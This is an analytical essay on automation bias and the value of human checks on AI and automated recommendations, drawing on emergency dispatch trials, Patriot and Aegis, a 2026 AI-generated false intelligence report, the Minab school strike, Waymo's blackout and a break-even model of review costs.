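A trial's design partly determines whether it finds overreliance or underreliance. The Copenhagen analysis included only correct alerts, so it could detect dispatchers ignoring good advice but not following bad advice. The 2025 trial in Pakistan could detect harm from wrong recommendations because it compared faulty advice with sound advice, but that comparison could not show any reluctance to use correct recommendations.

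| Trial | Setting | Time available | Remedy or type of support | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues | Live emergency calls, Copenhagen | Recognition took under two minutes on average | Alert on the dispatcher's screen | Recognition of confirmed arrests | 93.1% with alert, 90.5% without; underreliance |
| Spangler and colleagues | Live ambulance dispatch, Sweden | Median of 96 seconds from comparison to dispatch with advice | Highest-risk patient marked, with confidence colour | Ambulance sent first to the sickest patient | 68.3% with advice, 62.5% without; some underreliance |
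| Adam and colleagues | Online crisis-call summaries | No emergency deadline | Description in place of instruction | Difference in police calls by race and religion | Biased instructions caused disparities; overreliance, which descriptions reduced |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | Written cases, Pakistan | 75 minutes for six cases | 20 hours of AI training for everyone | Diagnostic reasoning score | 14 points lower with faulty advice; overreliance |
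| *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* | Written cases, AI-trained physicians | Not an emergency task | Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | Diagnostic reasoning score | 7.6 points higher with cues; aimed at overreliance |
| Goh and colleagues | Written cases | 60 minutes for up to six cases | Access to GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning score | 76% with access, 74% without; underreliance |

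Descriptive wording and the traffic light, the two remedies that clearly targeted overreliance, have so far been tested only outside live emergencies. A dispatch centre could try either on real calls, but it would need to analyse false alerts as well as true ones to tell whether its staff had become better at judging the advice or had only changed how often they followed it.

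## What does military experience show about human checks at high speed?

Public evidence about military checks comes mostly from accidents and near misses, because armed forces can't randomly hide warnings during real engagements the way the Copenhagen researchers did on live emergency calls. In some cases, a person had to approve the machine's output and approved a mistake. In 2026, officials caught a false intelligence report because they looked at it more closely shortly before acting on it. Such cases can show how a check fails or succeeds, but not how often.

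### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are similar air-defence systems that have operated for decades under different rules. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Crews can run either system at several levels of automation.

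| Who does what | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies the track | Three sets of rules, which the crew can switch on separately or together | Automatic identification mode |
| Software picks out threats, a person fires | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Software fires, a person can stop it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement mode |

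The duty officer's post resembles Patriot's semi-automatic mode, because her software recommends an engagement and nobody fires unless she decides to. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so the operator has to notice a mistake in time to intervene.

In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and noted that ballistic missiles leave crews very little time to decide. Critics said that the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave operators a further reason to trust it.

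The Navy tended to rely on the crew rather than on automation. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, and advised crews to send as many air units as possible to a contact that didn't respond correctly.

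During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two, which killed three people, began when coalition aircraft were misclassified. In the third, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system, so we can learn little from it about how Patriot crews judged their own software.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a series of human and machine failures. It judged that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. Some of the incidents happened in semi-automatic rather than automatic mode, with an operator confirming an engagement on a wrongly identified track, which is a commission error. Kahn and colleagues cite a later researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff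 is fully automatic in practice.

The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent disaster either, since the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner that Aegis had correctly identified.

### What the comparison can show about cause

The two systems' accidents involved both overreliance and underreliance on automation. They also show that a mode's name is a poor guide to who is actually deciding.

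Kahn and colleagues go further and argue that doctrine and training shaped these errors. This is plausible, particularly for Patriot, where the Army issued its guidance the year before the accidents and the Defense Science Board examined what happened. But the comparison can't separate the effect of doctrine from other differences. The accidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when the airliner approached, while the Patriot crews were on land with coalition aircraft overhead. Two misidentified aircraft and one airliner are also far too few to show that either service's approach is safer.

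The evidence about Navy doctrine also has a timing problem, because the 1991 manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident and may reflect lessons the Navy drew from it. The manual also encourages less scepticism of automation than it first appears to. If time was short and the crew could not get a correct friend-or-foe response, they were to "assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, an airliner with a faulty transponder would be in danger even from a crew trained to distrust its own equipment.

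A simulator could provide a fairer test. Researchers could randomly assign crews from one service to a default of automatic or semi-automatic engagement, give everyone the same training, and include some wrongly identified tracks. They could then repeat the trial, giving every crew the same default but varying the training. They would need to count missed attackers as well as wrongful engagements.

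### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a near miss that began with an analyst's question to a chatbot. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

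Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how the report was produced. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

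Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake and the use of AI. One source called the report "entirely false".

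CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to its questions. The accounts identify the people who caught the error only as officials, and do not explain what made them look again. It is therefore unclear whether a rule required a second look before any boarding, which would make the case evidence for that rule, or whether the military was lucky that somebody had doubts.

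The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An analyst who reads a chatbot's answer knows where it came from, but a commander who receives the same claim in the usual format does not, and military decision-makers are used to trusting documents of that kind. Until the late review, the analyst may therefore have been the only person who could treat the claim as a chatbot's output. A label saying that AI had helped to identify the cargo, with the manifest attached, would have given every later reader something to check.

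The ship case also shows that people can lose time they had for checking a report. Nobody needs to identify a ship's cargo within 60 seconds, but once commanders have sent aircraft and boarding parties in response to a report, anyone who doubts it has to stop an operation that many others already consider justified. It makes sense to put a decision checkpoint before the report circulates, and another before the boarding in case the first fails.

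The error may not have been unusual. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that one source told CNN similar false output had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some officials also said that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's article, several sources added that young analysts are more likely to trust these tools without questioning them enough. These are anonymous officials' impressions, and nobody has published a comparison of younger and older analysts on the same reports.

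### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its report by mid-October, so most information about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

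The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was inside the military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the attack, the school had its own website.

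According to the first accounts, the cause was old data. Sources told CNN in the spring that US Central Command, which ran the operation, had set the coordinates using intelligence that did not show the school. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were at fault, because they had supplied outdated information to the Maven Smart System. Maven is Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence to help planners find and rank targets. Neither account showed that Maven had nominated the school as a target.

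Bloomberg's later reporting on the Pentagon's investigation gives AI a larger part. Investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarises reports that an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

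Other safeguards were weak too. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Some people at Central Command also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

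If both accounts are right, the staff relied on a check that did not exist. They took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound, much as the Berlin students did with silent faults. But the company says the software used at Minab was never meant to find bad data. After the attack, Palantir reportedly built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies. Planners could still make the same mistake if nobody tells them which inconsistencies the tools can find.

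It remains unsettled whether Maven proposed the school as a target. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that it did. The New Indian Express writes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Both statements could be true, because software can recommend a target that a person then approves. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding.

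Whether Maven ranked the school as a target or a planner chose it by hand matters less for prevention than for blame, because both would have used the same wrong record and produced the same result. Another reviewer reading that database would have helped very little, but one with a recent satellite image or the school's website could have seen the error.

Military Times also reports that Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was roughly 60 per cent, according to Defense Department data. This alarming figure probably doesn't explain Minab, because the known failure concerned what a building was used for. A system that recognised every building perfectly could still have had the wrong label for this one.

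### Does approval show control?

At a hearing on AI in military targeting on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*). More than 120 House Democrats had raised the same issue in a March letter to the Pentagon, asking whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified that the target was accurate.

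An officer can approve a target because the form is complete and the legal justification reads well, but to verify it she needs evidence that could show the target is wrong, time to examine that evidence, and the authority to stop the strike. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. An officer who read only the draft would be checking the system's recommendation against a justification written by the same system. Nobody has shown that this happened at Minab, but the ship case involved a similar problem, because AI helped write the document that commanders relied on.

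The speed of the campaign suggests how little verification may have been possible. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours:

24 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets = 86 seconds per target

One officer checking all of these targets without a break would have had less than 90 seconds for each. This isn't an estimate of actual review time, because many people worked in parallel and could have prepared some targets months earlier. To judge the quality of the checks, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed each target, how long they spent, and what they looked at.

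The Pentagon argues that speed can decide a war. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* describes its aim of using AI to help commanders choose targets and move forces faster. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models, and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials also fear falling behind China, since an opponent that decides faster could keep an advantage throughout a war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while people still made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

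This argument is strong where the enemy sets the deadline. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile cannot delay, and a slow decision may kill the people the crew is meant to protect. The argument is weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years, because planners can check it before the war begins. This holds even if there are good military reasons to hit many sites at once, before the other side can react. The deadline at Minab came at least partly from the attackers' own plan, so they could have extended it or dropped the sites that nobody had checked recently.

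Faster software could allow better checks if it takes over routine sorting and people spend the time they save on doubtful targets. But if commanders use all of that time to strike more targets, each target gets no more attention than before. One source familiar with military policy told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. Officials also said that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

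### Proposals for better checks

Two articles in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, an online military publication, suggest what such guidance might contain. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High-Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for clear procedures on how staff may use AI and for human verification of lethal actions. He also wants after-action reports on where AI worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure.

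Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry more about how officers learn to command. They draw on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly comes partly from talent and partly from practice. Officers who routinely defer to software may never develop this ability. The article recommends "narrative audits", in which commanders record their reasoning, "cognitive red-teaming", which makes a habit of challenging decisions, and command records that log possible bias, with an analogue fallback for when the software is unavailable or untrustworthy.

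Both articles support these practices with conceptual arguments and past cases. No published trial appears to have tested any of these practices, in the form described, with military staff who receive some wrong advice from AI. The table shows what each practice might mean for the duty officer and the nearest evidence from other settings.

| Proposal | At the air-defence post | Nearest evidence |
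|---|---|---|
| Human verification of lethal actions | The officer confirms every engagement | Patriot operators confirmed engagements on wrongly identified tracks |
| After-action reports | Staff review both right and wrong recommendations | No direct test |
| Independent review boards | Outsiders investigate each failure | No direct test |
| Narrative audits | The officer records why she accepted or rejected a label | Requiring airline pilots to account for their performance had no significant effect |
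| Cognitive red-teaming | A colleague has the job of arguing against the label | Two-person student crews made about as many errors as individuals, but nobody had the job of objecting |
| Bias-logged records | The post records when officers defer to the software | No direct test |
| Analogue fallback | Officers can work from radar and radio alone | Airline pilots kept most manual skills but struggled to keep track of the flight |

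This evidence casts the most doubt on whether human verification is sufficient, because Patriot's semi-automatic mode already required an operator to confirm. Human verification might work better if the rule named the facts to compare, as explicit verification does. Narrative audits should require a reason for accepting a label as well as for rejecting one, so that rejecting takes no extra work. The officer could name one deciding fact at the time and record the rest of her reasoning afterwards.

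An analogue fallback has to use different information from the software. A printout of the targeting database would let staff keep working through a power cut, but it would repeat the database's errors, such as a school listed as a military site.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat claim that people in high-stakes operations accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when those recommendations are demonstrably wrong. This claim is too general, because the rate was about that high in Shaw and Nave's experiments but only about 8 per cent among the West Point cadets. A military organisation would therefore have to measure the rate among its own people.

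The article's concern about "algorithmic monoculture" is better founded. If every command uses the same model, all of them may miss the same deception, and their agreement will look like confirmation. American agencies currently use different AI tools under different rules, which may offer some accidental protection. The Pentagon could set one standard for checking AI output without requiring everyone to use the same model.

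### Why incidents can't give an error rate

The known cases can't show whether human checks usually fail. Mackiewicz's article lists seven cases and campaigns between 2015 and 2024, from an air strike on a hospital in Kunduz to the use of drones in Libya and Ukraine, in which Mackiewicz says automation contributed to civilian harm or put civilians in danger. Even if every entry is accurate, the list has the same gap as the counts of airline accidents, because it leaves out the wrong targets that operators rejected.

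Suppose two air-defence posts each have one wrongful engagement in a year. The figures below are illustrative.

| In one year | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to engage | 10,000 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 2 |
| Wrong ones that officers reject | 49 | 1 |
| Wrong ones that officers accept | 1 | 1 |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 98% | 50% |
| Wrong acceptances per 1,000 recommendations | 0.1 | 5 |

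Officers at Post A catch nearly everything and those at Post B catch only half, but newspapers would report one disaster at each post. An outsider who knows only about the disasters can't tell the posts apart, and might even demand that Post A copy Post B's procedures.

The figures for the first day of the war with Iran are just as incomplete. One school among more than 1,000 targets would mean an error rate below 0.1 per cent only if every other target was correct, which nobody outside the military can confirm. Other targets may have come from equally old records. The figure also leaves out the targets that reviewers removed, so it doesn't show how well the check worked. If they had removed none, it would hardly have been a check. If they had removed 100 wrong targets and missed one, it would have worked well most of the time, although the result was still terrible.

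The record also overrepresents errors that become public. The public learned about the Chinese ship because people talked to CNN, but journalists will rarely hear about an error that someone corrects before the report leaves the office. Wrongly rejected advice can be just as hard to see. If an officer dismisses a correct warning and the hostile aircraft turns back, nobody may ever learn that she was mistaken.

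Publishing more investigations would help people understand why particular failures happened. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also calls for the release of other investigations into civilian harm. But these investigations start only after harm has occurred, so even a complete set would leave out the cases where a check prevented it.

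To estimate an error rate, a military would have to record every recommendation and the reviewer's decision, and have independent auditors check random samples of both accepted and rejected recommendations. If the auditors found no mistakes in a sample of 300 accepted targets, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 1 per cent. That could still mean up to ten wrong targets in a day with 1,000 strikes. If secrecy prevented the military from publishing individual cases, it could still publish the totals.

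## When does a human check cost more than it saves?

A human check does more harm than good when people reject too much of the AI's correct advice, catch too little of its wrong advice, or take too long to review it. The duty officer's commander can work out roughly whether this is true at his post if he can estimate six numbers.

### The break-even rule

Suppose two air-defence posts use the same software. Staff at the first carry out every recommendation, while an officer at the second checks each one first. The software is wrong with probability p, and the officer catches a share r of its wrong recommendations. If acting on a wrong recommendation causes a loss of W, her check prevents an average loss of p × r × W per recommendation.

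She also makes mistakes of her own. The software is right with probability 1 − p, and she overturns a share s of its right recommendations, at a loss of V each time. The wait for her decision costs a further D per recommendation, on average. Her check pays when

p × r × W > (1 − p) × s × V + D

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical officer who catches 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and overturns 2 per cent of the right ones.

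| Hypothetical post: r = 0.4, s = 0.02, W = V = 100 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching wrong advice | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Lost by overturning right advice | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| The check pays if D is below | 0.1 | 6.4 |

This officer is 20 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. Yet if the software is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, almost any delay makes her check a net loss. If the error rate is below about 4.8 per cent, her check would do more harm than good even if it took no time.

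But the two losses are rarely equal. If shooting at the wrong aircraft is five times as bad as missing an attacker (W = 500), the check on the more reliable software is worth making as long as D is below 8.1. At a post that faces ballistic missiles, missing an attacker may be the worse error, and the same check could do harm.

The commander can't treat r as fixed, either. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so an update that lowers p will probably lower r as well. He should also count an error as caught only if the officer ends up with the right answer. When the only choice is whether to fire, rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one, but an officer who rejects "hostile" may still choose the wrong label from several others.

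When people can undo a mistake, they can measure every loss in minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does a similar calculation for consultants who used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities. They finished 6.8 minutes sooner than consultants without it but were right 13.9 percentage points less often. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes of a consultant's time.

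An engineer who supervises an AI agent could do the same for her reviews. Suppose each review takes three minutes, r and s are as in the table, and both kinds of error take equally long to fix. Reviewing then saves time if an error takes more than about 47 minutes to fix when the agent is wrong one time in five, or more than 50 hours when it is wrong one time in twenty.

### Do people improve on the machine?

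Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The average combines two opposite effects. Adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better than people (effect size −0.54), but the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46). In one experiment, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. In a bird identification task, the AI was also 73 per cent accurate, but people reached 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent, so people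 must have corrected well over half of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

If the law requires a human to decide, the question is whether AI helps that person decide better, and it usually does. If the machine could act alone, the commander needs to know whether adding a human check leads to better decisions.

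Later work on generative AI shows the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone (0.53) but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task, but the studies differed in other ways too. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents' mistakes could have affected the figures.

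Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical study gave participants one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. In the ten papers with such feedback, human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), while in the rest they did worse (−0.17). Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no study randomly varied the feedback. The objection still matters for the officer because it suggests that r and s depend partly on how her post trains her.

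None of these averages separates the errors people catch from those they introduce. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) publish the counts needed to do this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, using seven sets of clinical decisions. Clinicians first judged alone, then saw the output of an AI, often a simulated one, and made a final decision. The researchers also prove a condition for people to improve on the AI, which matches the break-even rule when losses are equal and there is no delay. The last three columns below follow from their counts.

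| Clinical task | AI's error rate | AI errors corrected (r) | Right outputs overturned (s) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% |
| Electrocardiograms | 30% | 29% | 17% | 38% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 11% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 14% |
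| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 12% |

The clinicians improved on the AI's answers in three of the seven tasks, the only ones where its error rate was above the break-even rate. In the other four, they made the answers less accurate.

Campagner and colleagues attribute those four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. This doesn't fit the knee scans, where radiologists corrected 66 per cent of the AI's errors, a larger share than the colorectal specialists who did improve on their AI. The radiologists relied on the AI too little, correcting 203 of its errors but overturning 249 of its right answers.

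All seven groups overturned more than 2 per cent of the correct advice, the rate used in the hypothetical example. The rates may differ in ordinary clinical work, because researchers chose the cases and clinicians knew they were in a study. But a commander who assumes that his officers almost never reject a correct warning should have evidence for it.

### When the reviewers run out of time

Suppose the software makes 60 recommendations an hour and a proper review of each takes three minutes. That is 180 minutes of work every hour, which fully occupies three reviewers and leaves no time for a hard case or a break.

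Three reviewers are therefore too few, because recommendations don't arrive at even intervals. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to teams that review AI output:

average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average service time

Here u is the share of time the team is busy, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The formula treats the team as one fast reviewer, so three people who each need three minutes per review have a service time of one minute. If c is 1, recommendations wait an average of 3 minutes when 45 arrive in an hour, 9 minutes when 54 arrive and 19 minutes when 57 arrive, and at 60 the queue grows without limit.

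In their model, busy reviewers also have a reason to check less, because every minute spent on one output delays the others. They let more low-risk and medium-risk outputs through unread and spend less time on the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo derive this mathematically and don't test it on reviewers. If real reviewers do the same, D rises and r falls together in a crisis, so a check that helps on a quiet night can do more harm than good in an emergency.

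A post can't work out how many reviewers it needs from an AI system's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. At 60 outputs an hour, that is about 24 reviews compared with 18.

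A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 overloaded one of Waymo's human checks. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages. This outage affected nearly a third of the city. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but their requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

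The delay also affected other people. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo admitted stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but declined to give figures. Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

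Waymo has since removed part of the check. In a regional outage, it can now send an instruction to the whole fleet, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This change may well be right, since so many cars crossed dark junctions and Waymo disclosed no serious trouble. But Waymo's account doesn't include how often a remote worker told a car not to go, so nobody outside the company can calculate what the check was saving.

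### What to do instead

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that if a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the action should fall under bounded autonomy, with limits set in advance, rather than go to a review queue. If 40 of the 60 hourly recommendations at the air-defence post only relabel tracks, and staff can easily reverse them, the software could carry those out itself. Reviewing the other 20 would take one person-hour, so the three reviewers would be busy a third of the time.

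In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) suggest how to divide work between people and software in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Software should balance electrical loads by itself, because people can't react within milliseconds. In steady operation, a person should supervise the software and be able to interrupt it. When service is being restored after a failure, a person should approve each important step. In an unexpected crisis, people should set the goals and limits, and the software should work within them. They based the scheme on standards and crisis research and did not test it in a trial.

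Automated pre-checks can also save reviewers time. Before a hostile label reaches the officer, a separate program could compare the track with the list of civil flights and flag any match. Like a second reviewer, this program needs different information from what the main software uses. Software could also handle the clear cases and pass only the ambiguous ones to a person, although mistakes it makes with confidence would still get through. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives how low the cost of a human review must be for this approach to cost less than automating every decision.

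Every check also needs a safe default for when nobody answers in time. For a track that might be an airliner, the default could be to hold fire, keep tracking and call the aircraft by radio, but for an incoming missile, holding fire may be more dangerous. A default that is safe in one case can also cause harm when many systems follow it at once. In San Francisco, stopped robotaxis were blocking each other, so some had to move before others could, according to a post from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school.

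Sometimes the simplest solution is to slow the machine's recommendations. A limit of 40 an hour would keep three reviewers busy two-thirds of the time and, by the same formula, cut the average wait to two minutes. An engineer can limit an AI agent this way because its work can usually wait, but an air-defence post can delay only recommendations about tracks that are still far away.

### Automatic action in the cockpit

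When a decision can't wait even a few seconds, the machine may have to act first. American F-16 fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Hard turns can make a pilot faint, and combat can take up all of a pilot's attention. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over. An unconscious pilot catches no errors, so r is zero, and both pilots would have died if the system had waited for their approval.

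The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and a count of rescues leaves out any occasion when the system pulled an aircraft up needlessly. But a fighter diving with an unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash if nothing else pulls it up.

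Air Combat Command states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. According to Defence Blog, the pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override it. The system therefore doesn't need approval to act, though a human check remains available as long as the pilot is conscious.

Few decisions suit automatic action as well as avoiding a crash into the ground. The danger is easy to define, the right response is nearly always to climb, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. An unnecessary missile launch may kill everyone on an airliner, so the success of Auto GCAS doesn't justify letting air-defence software fire by itself. It also doesn't settle who is responsible when an automatic action goes wrong.

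A mid-air collision in 2002 shows what can happen when a person overrules a machine that is right. On 1 July, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's system issued one to descend. The Tupolev's pilot followed the controller instead of the system. The Boeing's pilot also descended, as his system had instructed, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

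The two systems had coordinated their instructions, but the controller didn't know what those instructions were. He was covering two workstations alone, with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance. Under the break-even rule, this counts as a case where a person overturned correct advice, and the loss was enormous.

The crew had two contradictory orders and less than a minute to act, and the rules of the time did not make clear which order took priority, so it would be unfair to blame the accident simply on poor judgement. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them otherwise. A priority rule like this spares crews a decision they lack the time and information to make.

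### Average reliability and the unfamiliar crisis

People who want less human review can point to Überlingen, the queue of taxis, and the experiments in which people worsened the results of a machine that outperformed them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) favours human oversight but accepts part of this argument, holding that effective oversight must also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces.

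Their opponents reply that average reliability is a poor guide to how a machine will perform in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems can handle ordinary variation but may behave unpredictably when a failure spreads in a way nobody modelled. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, adds that fast, closely connected military systems can pass a wrong classification through several levels of command before anyone questions it. In that case W is much larger than the harm from one bad decision. Vuletić presents these points as theory and offers no data.

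The break-even rule shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the software is wrong 2 per cent of the time on ordinary nights and 30 per cent of the time in a crisis, and one recommendation in a hundred comes during a crisis. Its average error rate is then about 2.3 per cent, and if the hypothetical officer with r = 0.4 and s = 0.02 checked everything, she would do harm on average. In a crisis, though, her checks would do more good than harm as long as D stayed below 10.6. A commander who looked only at the average would abolish the check altogether, including in a crisis, when it is most needed.

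This assumes the officer judges as well in a crisis as on an ordinary night. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information make human judgement worse too. If her r fell to 0.1 and her s rose to 0.2, the check would do harm even if the software were wrong 30 per cent of the time. An unfamiliar situation is therefore a reason for human review only if people cope with it better than the machine does. The 2024 meta-analysis is consistent with this, since people improved on the AI where they were already better at the task.

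The commander also has to recognise the crisis. He could switch the post to fuller review when outside signs appear, such as radar jamming, closed airspace or an unfamiliar type of aircraft, rather than rely on the software's confidence. In San Francisco's power cut, though, fewer checks would probably have been better, because the event was unusual mainly in its scale and the cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights.

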